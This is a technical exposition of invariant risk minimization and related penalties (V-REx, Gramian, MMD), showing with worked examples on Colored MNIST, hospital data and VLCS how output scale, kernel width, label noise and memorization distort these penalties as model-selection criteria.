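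For the Gaussian model with linear features, Khezeli and colleagues proved that if there are more training domains than spurious features, then, apart from degenerate cases, any classifier that is optimal in all domains either ignores the spurious features or is zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same requirement on the number of domains for the original penalty, and the zero model is still allowed. For the construction with the balls, Khezeli and colleagues showed that the Gramian is close to singular, which explains why the IRM penalty is so small there. They did not show that their own penalty is large, and it cannot be, because it equals an excess loss that arises only on the few training examples outside the balls. Their penalty also fails on the two-bit problem if the model's output is the only feature, because the Gramian is then a single positive number and their penalty is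 zero exactly when the IRM penalty is.

When used in training, the new penalty averaged 76.8% accuracy on four of DomainBed's datasets with training-domain validation, against 75.4% for IRM and 77.0% for ERM. On Colored MNIST with oracle selection, it reached 54.4%, while the original IRM penalty reached 69.6%. Results on three small synthetic problems were also mixed. On one classification problem, only the new penalty beat chance; even a reference model trained without the spurious correlation failed to. On another problem, the original penalty did better.

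Huh and Baidya (2022) propose a more direct change in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*. They point out that the IRM penalty never compares domains with each other. For squared loss, the penalty is zero when $\mathbb{E}[fY]=\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ within each domain, but both sides can change together from one domain to another. They instead require $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ to be the same in all domains. In the two-bit problem this average is $ua+vb_e$. If the flip rates differ, it can be constant only if $v=0$, which removes the extra predictors.

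For linear problems, Huh and Baidya proved that their condition eliminates every spurious feature when there are more training domains than spurious features and the domains are in general position. Their proof does not assume Gaussian noise, so the result is broader than the earlier ones for IRM, but it requires just as many domains. With too few, the condition can still miss spurious features. In the Gaussian example, the sum of the spurious features satisfies the condition because its average product with the label is the same in both domains. Huh and Baidya also report that training with their penalty came close to the best possible accuracy in image problems where the original IRM penalty did much worse.

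Every repair still requires more domains than spurious features. Some repairs remove the extra two-bit predictors and so correct a flaw in the shortcut, but a better formula computed on the same features cannot supply the information that is missing when there are too few domains.

### When the right feature has the higher penalty

Conversely, a model that uses the right feature can have a high penalty when the rate of wrong labels differs between domains.

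With two hospitals and the two-bit notation again, the shape bit stands for a genuine sign of disease and the colour bit for a mark left by the scanner. One hospital records diagnoses carefully and the other doesn't, so the sign disagrees with the recorded label in 5% of cases in one hospital and 25% in the other. The mark happens to disagree with the label in 14% and 16% of cases. Averaged over the two hospitals, each bit agrees with the label 85% of the time, and the best predictor from either bit alone outputs $\pm0.7$. The two predictors have the same training error, so the choice between them depends only on the penalty.

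| Value computed from the two training hospitals | Genuine sign | Scanner's mark |
|---|---|---|
| IRM penalty | 0.157 | 0.0016 |
| V-REx penalty | 0.078 | 0.0008 |
| Gramian penalty, summed over domains | 0.080 | 0.0008 |
| Squared difference in $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ (Huh and Baidya's condition) | 0.078 | 0.0008 |

All four values are about a hundred times higher for the genuine sign. In a third hospital where the scanner's mark is right only 10% of the time, the selected model would be wrong on 90% of patients.

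In the regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, one domain is also noisier than the other, but the IRM penalty of the correct predictor is zero because the example uses a different kind of noise. Adding random error to a numerical label leaves its average unchanged, so the best prediction from the cause is the same in both domains. Randomly flipping a yes-or-no label pulls its average towards zero, so the right output for a positive sign is 0.9 in the careful hospital and 0.5 in the careless one. No single output is right for both. The IRM penalty detects this, but it can't distinguish a difference in the feature from a difference in the labelling.

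The original definition of invariance fails in the same way, since the average label given the genuine sign differs between the hospitals. A developer who suspects uneven labelling would have to account for it before comparing penalties, for instance by having the same experts relabel a sample from each hospital. Otherwise, selecting for a low penalty favours features whose errors happen to be spread evenly across the hospitals.

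Tiny differences in noise matter if the developer requires a penalty of exactly zero. Kamath and colleagues started with three training domains that all had a shape noise of 0.25. To imitate the random error of a finite sample, they changed the shape noise to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251 and made similarly small changes to the colour-flip rates. With the original rates, the invariant predictor has the lowest loss of all predictors with zero penalty. With the altered rates, the zero model is the only predictor with zero slope in all three domains, so it is the only one with zero penalty. Training with a moderate penalty weight gave nearly the same results for both sets of rates, but at some larger weight the predictor trained with the altered rates abruptly collapsed to zero.

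A tolerance avoids the collapse, but it has to be wide enough to cover sampling error, which can be larger than the differences of interest. In the two-bit problem with 10% noise, the invariant predictor has a true penalty of zero, but its penalty measured on 10,000 examples from each of the two domains would average about 0.00018 because of sampling error. That is about thirteen times the ERM predictor's true penalty of 0.000014, so the penalty could not reliably rank the invariant predictor ahead of ERM's on samples of that size.

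## Colored MNIST: rescaling a model changes its IRM penalty and its MMD but none of its predictions

The IRM penalty depends on the size of a model's outputs, so two models that predict the same class for every image can have very different penalties. Collecting more data shrinks sampling error but does not remove this effect. MMD has a similar weakness because it changes with the size of the features.

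For Colored MNIST, simple arithmetic shows the effect. Code the labels as $+1$ and $-1$, and let a model output $+c$ for one class and $-c$ for the other. The sign gives the predicted class, so the positive number $c$ affects only the model's confidence. (In a network with one output per class, multiplying all outputs by the same positive number likewise leaves the largest one largest.) Let $m$ be the average product of the model's sign and the label, which is $2p-1$ for a model with accuracy $p$. Colour has $m=0.6$ in one training domain and 0.8 in the other, while shape has $m=0.5$ in both. With squared loss, the slope $2(\mathbb{E}[f^2]-\mathbb{E}[fY])$ from the two-bit problem becomes $2c(c-m)$, so

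$$\text{IRM penalty in the domain}=4c^2(c-m)^2 .$$

| Output size $c$ | Mean penalty, colour only | Mean penalty, shape only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.0196 | 0.0784 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.0 |

Each column describes one classifier, with the same accuracy in every row. If both models have the same output size, the colour model has the lower penalty whenever $c$ is above 0.625. If the sizes differ, either can have the lower penalty. At $c=1$ the colour model has a higher penalty than a shape model with $c=0.5$, but when shrunk to $c=0.01$ its penalty is about 400 times lower than that of a shape model with $c=0.7$.

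The cross-entropy loss has the same problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues write the gradient of the logistic loss as the prediction error multiplied by the features, so the gradient depends directly on the size of the features. With this loss, the best-fitting shape model has zero penalty. Doubling its raw output raises the probability it gives its predicted label from 75% to 90%. Its penalty rises to 0.109 per domain, well above the 0.0075 of the best-fitting colour model.

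For a network that fits every training example, larger outputs lower the penalty. If the raw output is 2 in favour of the correct label on every example, the cross-entropy penalty is 0.057 per domain, and at 10 it is about 0.0000002. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) cites an earlier observation that the penalty is the same for all solutions with zero loss. It also shows that when a linear model can separate the data perfectly, training with the penalty and a vanishing amount of weight decay leads to the separator with the largest margin, which need not be the invariant one. A developer should therefore compute the penalty on held-out examples.

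How much scale matters depends on how the candidates were trained. Once ERM has converged, no common rescaling of a model's outputs lowers its average loss, so converged ERM models are roughly comparable on their training data without any correction. Networks that were stopped early, trained with strong weight decay or made overconfident by overfitting need a correction for scale before they are compared.

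Training with a heavy penalty can also shrink the outputs almost to zero, as it did with the altered noise rates in the two-bit problem. For a model that can use only colour and is trained on the average squared loss plus $\lambda$ times the average penalty, this happens once $\lambda$ exceeds about 25. The objective is then lowest at an output size of about 0.01, because losing nearly all predictive value adds less to the objective than the penalty would at larger outputs.

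### Arjovsky's comparison of penalties

Arjovsky and colleagues dealt with scale when they designed the penalty, but only for training. They began with a linear classifier $w$ on features $\Phi$, under squared loss. An obvious measure of how badly $w$ suits a domain is its squared distance from that domain's best classifier $w_e^*$, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{dist}}=\|w-w_e^*\|^2$.

They tried this measure on their regression example, in which $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ an effect. The features were $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and the classifier was $w=(1,0)$, which ignores the second feature. The model therefore predicts $X_1$ whatever the value of $c$. They compared $\mathbb{D}_{\text{dist}}$ with an alternative that avoids computing the best classifier,

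$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}=\big\|\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w-\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]\big\|^2 .$$

For the domain with $\sigma^2=10$, the two measures work out as follows.

| Weight $c$ on the spurious variable | $\mathbb{D}_{\text{dist}}$ | $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

$\mathbb{D}_{\text{dist}}$ jumps at $c=0$. When $c$ is tiny but not zero, the domain's best classifier puts an enormous weight on the second feature, whereas $w$ puts zero weight there. As $c$ grows, that weight shrinks and the measure falls, so the penalty is smaller when the features carry the spurious variable more strongly. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the measure approaches zero for large $c$, but their formulas give a floor of 0.83 in this domain and 0.91 in the other, because the best classifier's weight on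 $X_1$ also differs from 1. Adding strong regularization to the regression did not fix the problem. They chose $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$, which is smooth and has its minimum at the invariant features.

Multiplying the features by $\gamma$ and the classifier's weights by $1/\gamma$ leaves the predictions and the loss unchanged but multiplies $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ by $\gamma^2$. Training could therefore drive $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ to zero by shrinking the features, without learning anything. To prevent this, Arjovsky fixes the classifier, eventually at the single number 1, and treats $\Phi$ as the whole model. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) likewise justifies this step on the grounds that any nonzero multiplier can be absorbed into the features, so setting it to 1 loses nothing.

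With the multiplier fixed, a model can no longer shrink its outputs without changing its ordinary loss. The loss therefore controls the scale of the outputs when the training objective contains both the loss and the penalty. Selecting models by the penalty alone removes this control.

### MMD and the width of the kernel

The width $\sigma$ of the Gaussian kernel $k(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ determines how far apart two examples can be and still count as similar. If the features are rescaled but $\sigma$ is not, MMD changes.

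Take a single feature with the distribution $\mathcal N(0,1)$ in one domain and $\mathcal N(1,1)$ in the other. *Sobolev Regularized MMD Gradient Flow* (2026) gives a closed form for the average similarity between a point and a Gaussian distribution. Averaging that formula over the point as well gives, for features multiplied by $s$ and a kernel of width 1,

$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+2s^2}}\left(1-\exp\!\Big(-\frac{s^2}{2(1+2s^2)}\Big)\right).$$

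| Features multiplied by | Squared MMD | Best possible domain classifier, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 69 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 69 |

The best domain classifier guesses the domain from which side of the midpoint the feature falls on. The midpoint moves with the features, so the classifier's accuracy does not change. MMD falls when the features shrink, because all examples then look similar, and also when they grow, because hardly any two examples then look similar, even within a domain. *Semi-Supervised Translation with MMD Networks* (2018) describes the second case in training, where a kernel width that is too small leaves each point's neighbourhood effectively empty and the gradients vanish.

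Rescaling can reverse a ranking by MMD. Suppose one candidate has the features above at their original size, and a second has domain means two standard deviations apart but features a tenth as large. The best domain classifier is right 69% of the time for the first candidate and 84% for the second, so the second's domains are easier to tell apart. But the second has a squared MMD of 0.038, against 0.177 for the first, so selection by low MMD would prefer it. A developer could easily make this mistake, since PyTorch's *MaximumMeanDiscrepancy* metric has a fixed kernel width of 1.0 by default.

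DomainBed's MMD averages Gaussian kernels over several widths, as *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) describes. These widths are fixed. *Adaptive Methods for Aggregated Domain Generalization* (2021) reproduces DomainBed's hyperparameter table, in which the only setting specific to MMD is the weight of the penalty in the loss. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) uses DomainBed's MMD code but also searches over the inverse of the width. For several datasets, it chooses settings by oracle selection.

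Using a fixed list of kernel widths makes the MMD somewhat less sensitive to scale. For the example above, averaging the squared MMD over seven widths, spaced in equal ratios from 0.022 to 22, gives 0.052, 0.057 and 0.054 at scales of 0.1, 1 and 10. The average still falls to 0.020 at a scale of 0.01 and to 0.014 at 100.

Distances between examples grow with the number of features, and real networks have many. For photographs, DomainBed uses a ResNet-50, whose final feature layer has 2,048 values. If these were independent with variance 1, even the widest of the seven kernels would give two examples from the same domain an average similarity of only 0.017. Halving every feature value would raise this to 0.36, and doubling every value would lower it to less than one in ten million. Squared MMD cannot exceed the sum of the two within-domain averages, so the doubled features would have an MMD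 of practically zero however different the domains were. Correlations between real features weaken this effect, but a range of kernels that is wide enough for one feature can still be far too narrow for a network's full set of features.

### Why a trained domain classifier also depends on scale

The size of the features can affect how far a trained domain classifier falls short of the best possible accuracy, which is 69% in the table.

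Suppose one feature is a domain signal of $-0.5$ or $+0.5$ plus noise of variance 1, and another feature is the noise alone. Subtracting the second feature from the first identifies the domain with 100% accuracy. Shrinking both features preserves this information, but the weights needed for the subtraction must grow in proportion, and weight decay penalizes the square of the weights. If the features are small enough, a classifier with fixed weight decay learns tiny weights proportional to the difference between the domains' averages for each feature. That difference is zero for the noise, so the classifier uses only the first feature, and its accuracy falls towards 69%.

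DomainBed's search includes several settings that can make scale matter. For C-DANN, an algorithm that trains features against a domain classifier, *Adaptive Methods for Aggregated Domain Generalization* lists the classifier's learning rate, weight decay, number of steps and a gradient penalty, which limits how steeply the classifier's output can change with the features. Weight decay and the gradient penalty are zero by default, but the random search draws positive values for both. Training for a limited number of steps at a fixed learning rate also handicaps a classifier that needs large weights. The classifier's accuracy does have fixed end points, since chance and 100% mean the same for every model.

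### Fitting the scale before computing the IRM penalty

The simplest way to stop rescaling from changing the IRM penalty is to multiply the outputs by the single number that minimizes the loss on all training domains pooled, then compute the penalty. With cross-entropy this is known as temperature scaling. Under squared loss in Colored MNIST, it brings the output size to 0.7 for the colour model and 0.5 for the shape model, whatever the sizes were before. The penalties are then 0.0196 for colour and 0 for shape, which correctly ranks the shape model as better.

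A developer has to fit a single multiplier for all domains. Fitting one per domain would make every slope zero, so every model would look invariant. The spread of the per-domain values is still informative, since they differ for colour (0.6 and 0.8) and match for shape (0.5 in both domains). Calibration can also serve as a selection rule. The developer should fit the multiplier on held-out data. If a network classifies every training example correctly, its cross-entropy loss on the training set keeps falling as the multiplier grows, so the best multiplier is infinite and the penalty goes to zero whichever features the network uses.

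The corrected penalty still favours weak models. After fitting, it equals $4\bar m^2$ times the variance of $m$ across domains, where $\bar m$ is the average of $m$. A weak cue that is right 60% of the time in one domain and 50% in the other has the same gap in $m$ as colour, but its penalty is 0.0004, about a fiftieth of colour's. The Gramian penalty of Khezeli and colleagues is $(c-m)^2$ in this problem, which gives 0.01 for both cues after fitting. This penalty also requires fitting, because at $c=1$ it averages 0.10 for colour and 0.25 for shape, which wrongly ranks colour ahead of shape.

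Fitting the multiplier doesn't change the penalties or the ranking in the two-bit problem or the two-hospital example, because the extra predictors with zero penalty, the genuine sign, and the scanner's mark already have their best pooled scale.

### Standardizing the features or adapting the kernel

For MMD, a developer can either standardize the features, by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, or leave them unchanged and set the kernel's width from the data. *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization* (2022) sets $\sigma^2$ to the median squared distance between examples, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses the mean, and the domain-adaptation library dalib keeps a running estimate of the mean during training. TensorFlow's documentation suggests the standard deviation of the predictions as a first guess for the width.

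Both remedies correct the ranking of the two candidates above.

| | Means 1 standard deviation apart, original size | Means 2 standard deviations apart, a tenth the size |
|---|---|---|
| Best domain classifier, accuracy (%) | 69 | 84 |
| Squared MMD, width 1 | 0.177 | 0.038 |
| Squared MMD, standardized features, width 1 | 0.177 | 0.556 |
| Squared MMD, width from the mean squared distance | 0.157 | 0.463 |

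Standardization must use the pooled data. If the developer standardizes each domain separately, $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and $\mathcal N(1,1)$ both become $\mathcal N(0,1)$, so MMD falls to zero and the domain classifier does no better than chance, although the original model still treats the domains differently. After standardization, a feature that the model's last layer ignores also has as much influence as one that the layer depends on. In Arjovsky's regression example, $cX_2$ would have full influence for every nonzero $c$, even though the classifier gives it no weight.

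Setting the width from the data makes MMD independent of overall scale, but the developer must still choose a multiple of the typical distance, and that choice can change the ranking. Suppose two candidates each have one feature with distribution $\mathcal N(0,1)$ in the first domain. In the second domain it is $\mathcal N(0.5,1)$ for one candidate, a shift in the mean, and $\mathcal N(0,0.25)$ for the other, a narrower spread. With the width from the mean squared distance, the squared MMD is 0.043 for the shift and 0.051 for the narrower spread. At twice that width the values are 0.021 and 0.010, so the order reverses. MMD mostly measures differences in the mean when the kernel is wide, and also measures differences in shape when it is narrower.

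Mixing several widths is a common compromise. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* adds up five kernels, with widths from an eighth of the data-based width to twice it, and *Semi-Supervised Translation with MMD Networks* found that training succeeded in a much wider range of settings with a mixture. But in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026), which trains language models to predict numbers, replacing one well-chosen width with three lowered accuracy on four of five tasks and raised it by 0.1 points on the other.

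Another option is to compute MMD at many widths and keep the largest value, which does not depend on the features' scale as long as the range of widths is broad enough. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (2019) uses this rule to choose a width for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution, and the rule beat the median rule on two datasets. According to the paper, the largest MMD may not be the best target, since other work chooses the width that gives the test the most power to detect a difference. Neither target uses the labels, so at the best width for detecting a difference between hospitals, MMD may respond mainly to differences that do not affect the diagnosis.

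## VLCS photographs: the IRM penalty compared with accuracy in trained networks

The constructed problems assumed unlimited data from each training domain. Real networks train on a finite sample, and a large network can memorize it, which brings its IRM penalty on those examples close to zero whatever features it uses. A developer who ranks candidate networks by their penalty on the training data may therefore be ranking them by how much they have overfitted.

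In 2021 Ye and colleagues compared the IRM penalty with accuracy on VLCS, a set of photographs from four collections. In two of their four settings, the algorithm with the lowest average penalty had by far the lowest accuracy. Overfitting is one likely reason, and its effect on the penalty can be calculated by hand.

### How memorizing the training set removes the penalty

With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the margin $z$ of an example is the model's raw output multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the model is right. The logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$. Multiplying the output by $w$ changes the loss to $\ln(1+e^{-wz})$, whose slope at $w=1$ is $-z/(1+e^{z})$.

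| Margin | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | +2.86 |
| −1 | 1.31 | +0.73 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.033 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | −0.00045 |

The IRM penalty squares the average slope in each domain, and this average can be close to zero for two reasons. In a well-calibrated model with noisy labels, positive and negative slopes cancel. For example, the best shape model for Colored MNIST has a slope of −0.275 on the three quarters of images it gets right and +0.824 on the quarter it gets wrong, so the average is zero. In a network that has memorized its training set, every example is classified correctly and every slope is tiny. The penalty is close to zero in both cases, but it is evidence about the features only in the first.

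Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) proved in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that the original definition of IRM fails in the same way. If a model has zero loss in every training domain, no domain can have a better classifier than the shared one, because a loss cannot fall below zero. The model therefore satisfies the condition for invariance on its training sample even if it relies on colour. Rosenfeld and colleagues needed a network with a sharp switch at the edge of its training data to make the penalty fail, but here the network only has to be large enough to fit a finite sample. Lin and colleagues point out that large networks can do this even under strong regularization. This failure becomes less likely with more data, unlike those in the constructed problems.

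*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* shows that the penalty must be small whenever the training loss is small, even if the loss is not zero. Suppose the total training loss is $\delta$, and the slope of a domain's loss changes by at most $L$ times any change in the multiplier. Moving the multiplier downhill by the slope divided by $L$ then lowers that domain's loss by at least the squared slope divided by $2L$. The loss cannot become negative, so the squared slope, which is the penalty, is at most $2L\delta$. With squared loss and outputs near $\pm1$, $L$ is about 2, and a total training loss of 0.001 limits each domain's penalty to 0.004. That is about a fifth of the 0.0196 penalty for colour on Colored MNIST after its scale has been fitted. The bound depends on how well the model fits, not on which features it uses.

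The same fit makes the V-REx penalty, the variance of the losses across domains, almost zero. Suppose a network has margins of 8 in one domain and 10 in the other. Its losses are 0.00034 and 0.000045. The first is more than seven times the second, but their variance is only 0.00000002. Lin and colleagues report a similar proof for V-REx. The Gramian penalty of Khezeli and colleagues is also close to zero, because it is an excess loss, which is never larger than the loss itself.

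### Reading the penalty on held-out data

Memorized labels are no use on new images, so a network's mistakes reappear on held-out data from the training domains, and so does its penalty. But the penalty then mostly reflects overconfidence. Take two networks that have memorized their Colored MNIST training sets and give every image a raw output of size 10. On new images, one follows colour and the other follows shape. (Real networks would mix the two cues, so this is a simplification.)

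| Value on held-out images, averaged over the two domains | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| IRM penalty, raw output of 10 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| IRM penalty, after fitting one scale | 0.0075 | 0 |
| V-REx penalty, raw output of 10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| V-REx penalty, after fitting one scale | 0.0075 | 0 |

Without a correction for scale, the held-out IRM penalty wrongly ranks the colour network above the shape network. The shape network makes mistakes more often, and each confident mistake adds a lot to the IRM penalty. The V-REx penalty ranks the two correctly at either scale, because the shape network is wrong equally often in both domains. The IRM penalty also ranks them correctly if the scale is fitted first.

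Held-out sets are small, though, and sampling error raises the measured penalty. With 500 images per domain, the fitted shape model would have an average measured penalty of about 0.0005, although its true penalty is zero. This is well below colour's penalty of 0.0075, so the test would work on Colored MNIST, where colour's reliability differs by ten points between the domains, but it would miss a much smaller difference. Holding out images also does not help detect spurious features that look the same in all training domains, such as the sum in the Gaussian example.

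### The penalty during ordinary training

Lin and colleagues tracked the IRM penalty during ERM training on Colored MNIST, without including it in the loss. They used small fully connected networks with hidden layers of 64 to 1,024 units, trained on 10,000 or 20,000 images. They also tracked the share of test images whose predicted class can change when their colour is changed, which directly measures reliance on the spurious feature.

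At the start of training, the penalty and the networks' reliance on colour were both low. Both rose quickly as the networks learned colour. Reliance on colour then fell somewhat as they learned shape, and levelled off at 60–70% of images. The penalty kept falling and had practically vanished by the end. It vanished sooner in larger networks and with fewer training images.

Going by these curves, a developer who saves checkpoints during training and keeps the one with the lowest penalty would keep either an untrained network or one that has memorized its data while relying on colour for most images. Requiring a minimum accuracy excludes the untrained network but favours the one that has memorized its data.

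Training with a penalty did not prevent this. The penalty fell to zero in runs with IRM, V-REx and InvRat (which estimates violations of invariance with additional networks), but 20–40% of predictions still depended on colour.

### Four algorithms on four photo collections

VLCS contains 10,729 photographs in five classes, and its domains are the collections VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09. Ye and colleagues left out one collection at a time, trained on the other three, and ran each of four algorithms 12 times per setting. Besides ERM and IRM, they used Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, and group DRO, which gives more weight to the domain with the highest loss. They recorded the IRM penalty and the accuracy on the worst of the four collections. Values in the table are averages over the 12 runs.

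| | Without Caltech101 | Without LabelMe | Without SUN09 | Without VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, worst-domain accuracy (%) | 72.54 | 61.48 | 62.76 | 65.59 |
| Mixup, worst-domain accuracy (%) | 72.87 | 62.10 | 63.91 | 63.81 |
| Group DRO, worst-domain accuracy (%) | 70.55 | 61.64 | 60.17 | 62.35 |
| IRM, worst-domain accuracy (%) | 38.64 | 38.84 | 31.33 | 39.50 |
| ERM, penalty (× 0.0001) | 1.78 | 1.48 | 1.43 | 1.63 |
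| Mixup, penalty (× 0.0001) | 75.4 | 57.7 | 65.5 | 48.3 |
| Group DRO, penalty (× 0.0001) | 9.42 | 2.13 | 2.6 | 1.94 |
| IRM, penalty (× 0.0001) | 2.59 | 0.96 | 0 | 2.71 |

IRM has the lowest average penalty in the settings without LabelMe and without SUN09, where it is 23 and 31 points less accurate than ERM, respectively. ERM has the lowest penalty in the other two settings. With the sign flipped so that $+1$ means lower penalties always go with higher accuracy, Spearman's rank correlation over the four algorithms is −0.4, −1.0, −0.8 and +0.4, in the order of the columns. A correlation over four algorithms is crude, but it has the wrong sign in three of the four settings.

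Suppose a developer treats the four averages in each column as four candidates. The next table shows the accuracy that different rules would give.

| Rule | Without Caltech101 | Without LabelMe | Without SUN09 | Without VOC2007 | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest penalty | ERM | IRM | IRM | ERM | 52.1 |
| Highest accuracy on held-out training-domain images | Mixup | Mixup | Mixup | ERM | 66.1 |
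| Lowest penalty, after dropping IRM for its low held-out accuracy | ERM | ERM | ERM | ERM | 65.6 |

Choosing by held-out accuracy selects the best of the four algorithms every time, although Mixup's advantage over ERM is about a point or less and smaller than the spread between runs. IRM's held-out accuracy was between 45% and 52%, while the other three algorithms scored between 73% and 85%, so any accuracy check would have excluded it. Ye and colleagues recommend such a check before using any measure of invariance, including their own index. The third rule follows that advice and so avoids choosing IRM. Once IRM is excluded, the penalty does not improve the choice, since it favours ERM in every setting.

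### Why the VLCS test is weak evidence against a well-measured penalty

The IRM models are easy to criticize because they were badly trained. Ye and colleagues used DomainBed's default settings without a search, and they attribute the poor results to unsuitable hyperparameters. IRM can do much better on these photographs. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* also reports results for training on Caltech101, LabelMe and VOC2007 and testing on SUN09, where IRM with a penalty weight of 1 reached 58.4% accuracy and ERM reached 57.7%.

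Worst-domain accuracy can also come from a training domain instead of the unseen one. Caltech101 is an easy collection, and ERM classifies 99% of its held-out images correctly when it is among the training domains. When Caltech101 was left out of training, IRM's worst-domain accuracy of 38.64% was the same as its held-out accuracy on SUN09, one of the training domains. The low score was therefore not a failure to generalize to a new domain.

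The measurements are also noisy. In nine of the sixteen combinations of algorithm and setting, the standard deviation between runs is larger than the average penalty. Without LabelMe, IRM's average penalty is 0.96 with a standard deviation of 3.31, while ERM's is 1.48 with a standard deviation of 1.03 (all in units of 0.0001). If the runs are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen IRM run has a lower penalty than a randomly chosen ERM run about 56% of the time without LabelMe, 62% without SUN09, and 42% and 45% in the other two settings. The penalty therefore hardly distinguished broken models from working ones, and the broken ones did not reliably get lower penalties.

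Some measured penalties must have been negative, because IRM's average without SUN09 is zero with a standard deviation of 4.77. DomainBed's code estimates the squared slope by measuring the slope on two halves of a batch and multiplying the results. This estimate is right on average, but it is negative whenever the two slopes have opposite signs. A developer who ranks single runs by the lowest value will tend to pick whichever algorithm has the widest spread around zero. Averaging the estimate over many batches before ranking would reduce this problem.

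Mixup's result doesn't depend on noise. Its accuracy is within two points of ERM's in every setting, but its penalty is 30 to 46 times higher. Ye and colleagues call this a bias of the penalty towards particular algorithms. A difference in confidence could explain it. Mixup trains on blended labels, which discourages large outputs, and the penalty of a well-fitted network depends strongly on output size. In a two-class problem with three training domains, if every example had the same margin, a margin of 6.8 would give about ERM's penalty and a margin of 4.5 about Mixup's. Fitting one scale per model before computing the penalty would show how much of the gap is due to output scale, but Ye and colleagues compared unscaled values.

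### Can a training penalty also select the training settings?

Ye and colleagues conclude from the VLCS results that a quantity that is part of the training process cannot serve as the metric for choosing training hyperparameters. As a general claim, this is false, because developers train with the cross-entropy loss and routinely choose the learning rate by the same loss on held-out data.

For one hyperparameter, the weight $\lambda$ of the penalty, the conclusion holds. Let $R_1$ and $P_1$ be the loss and penalty of the model that minimizes the objective at weight $\lambda_1$, and $R_2$ and $P_2$ those at a larger weight $\lambda_2$. Each model is the best at its own weight, so

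$$R_1+\lambda_1P_1\le R_2+\lambda_1P_2 \quad\text{and}\quad R_2+\lambda_2P_2\le R_1+\lambda_2P_1 .$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)(P_2-P_1)\le 0$, so the penalty can only fall or stay the same as the weight grows. A developer who chooses the weight by the lowest training penalty will always pick the largest weight on the list. Choosing by the training loss alone would give a weight of zero, and combining the penalty and the loss requires a relative weight between them, which is $\lambda$ again.

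Whether the largest weight works best depends on the problem. In the Colored MNIST experiments by Ye and colleagues, worst-domain accuracy rose steadily as the weight increased up to 1,000, so choosing the lowest penalty would have selected the best setting. On VLCS, the default weight was apparently already too large. Measuring the penalty on held-out data does not solve this, because a network whose outputs have collapsed to zero has no penalty on new images either.

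The argument does not apply to the ERM, Mixup and group DRO models on VLCS, whose training did not include the penalty.

### Bayesian IRM and Sparse IRM

Lin and colleagues responded to memorization by changing the penalty. Bayesian IRM replaces the single classifier on top of the features with a probability distribution over classifiers (a posterior), which narrows as data accumulate. It estimates one posterior from the pooled data and one for each domain. The penalty measures how much better, on average, classifiers drawn from a domain's own posterior perform on that domain's data than classifiers drawn from the pooled posterior. If the features are invariant, the posteriors agree and the penalty approaches zero as the data grow.

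Two shortcuts keep the computation manageable. A single gradient step from the shared posterior approximates each domain's posterior, and the same random draws are used for both, so much of the sampling noise cancels. Training took 1.5 times as long as with IRM for a small network and 1.1 times as long for a ResNet-18. The gain was largest when training data were scarce. The table gives accuracy in the Colored MNIST test domain. The last column shows, for reference, the accuracy of a network trained by ERM on data without the spurious feature.

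| Training images | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Bayesian IRM | ERM without the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.80 | 67.45 | 69.12 | 69.97 | 72.45 |
| 20,000 | 13.58 | 58.67 | 63.35 | 67.02 | 69.45 |
| 10,000 | 18.20 | 35.60 | 43.17 | 66.40 | 66.99 |
| 5,000 | 21.04 | 26.19 | 32.55 | 60.01 | 64.15 |

Network size also matters. With 10,000 images, V-REx fell from 55.2% to 32.4% when the hidden layers grew from 64 to 1,024 units, and Bayesian IRM fell from 67.4% to 63.5%.

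Ordinary regularization helped IRM less. On 10,000 images without weight decay, IRM had 95% training accuracy and 22% test accuracy. With a weight decay of 0.01, these were 65% and 50%, and with 0.1, both were at chance. Early stopping raised the best test accuracy only to 51%. The 95% training accuracy is a warning sign because colour alone is right on only 85% of the training images. A developer can check for such a gap before trusting any penalty computed on training data.

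Memorization cannot be the whole explanation, however. Lin and colleagues also fitted a linear regression with four inputs, which cannot memorize hundreds of noisy examples. When they cut the sample from 5,000 to 500, IRM's test error still rose from 2.15 to 13.75, while Bayesian IRM's rose from 1.82 to 3.86. Small samples evidently weaken the penalty even without memorization.

The Bayesian penalty can fail as a criterion for choosing among trained networks because it is Bayesian only about the last layer. If the feature extractor has memorized the training labels, the features look the same in every domain, the posteriors agree, and the penalty on training data is again close to zero. The good results all concern training, and they show that using the penalty there steered networks away from such solutions, but not that the penalty would detect one in a trained network.

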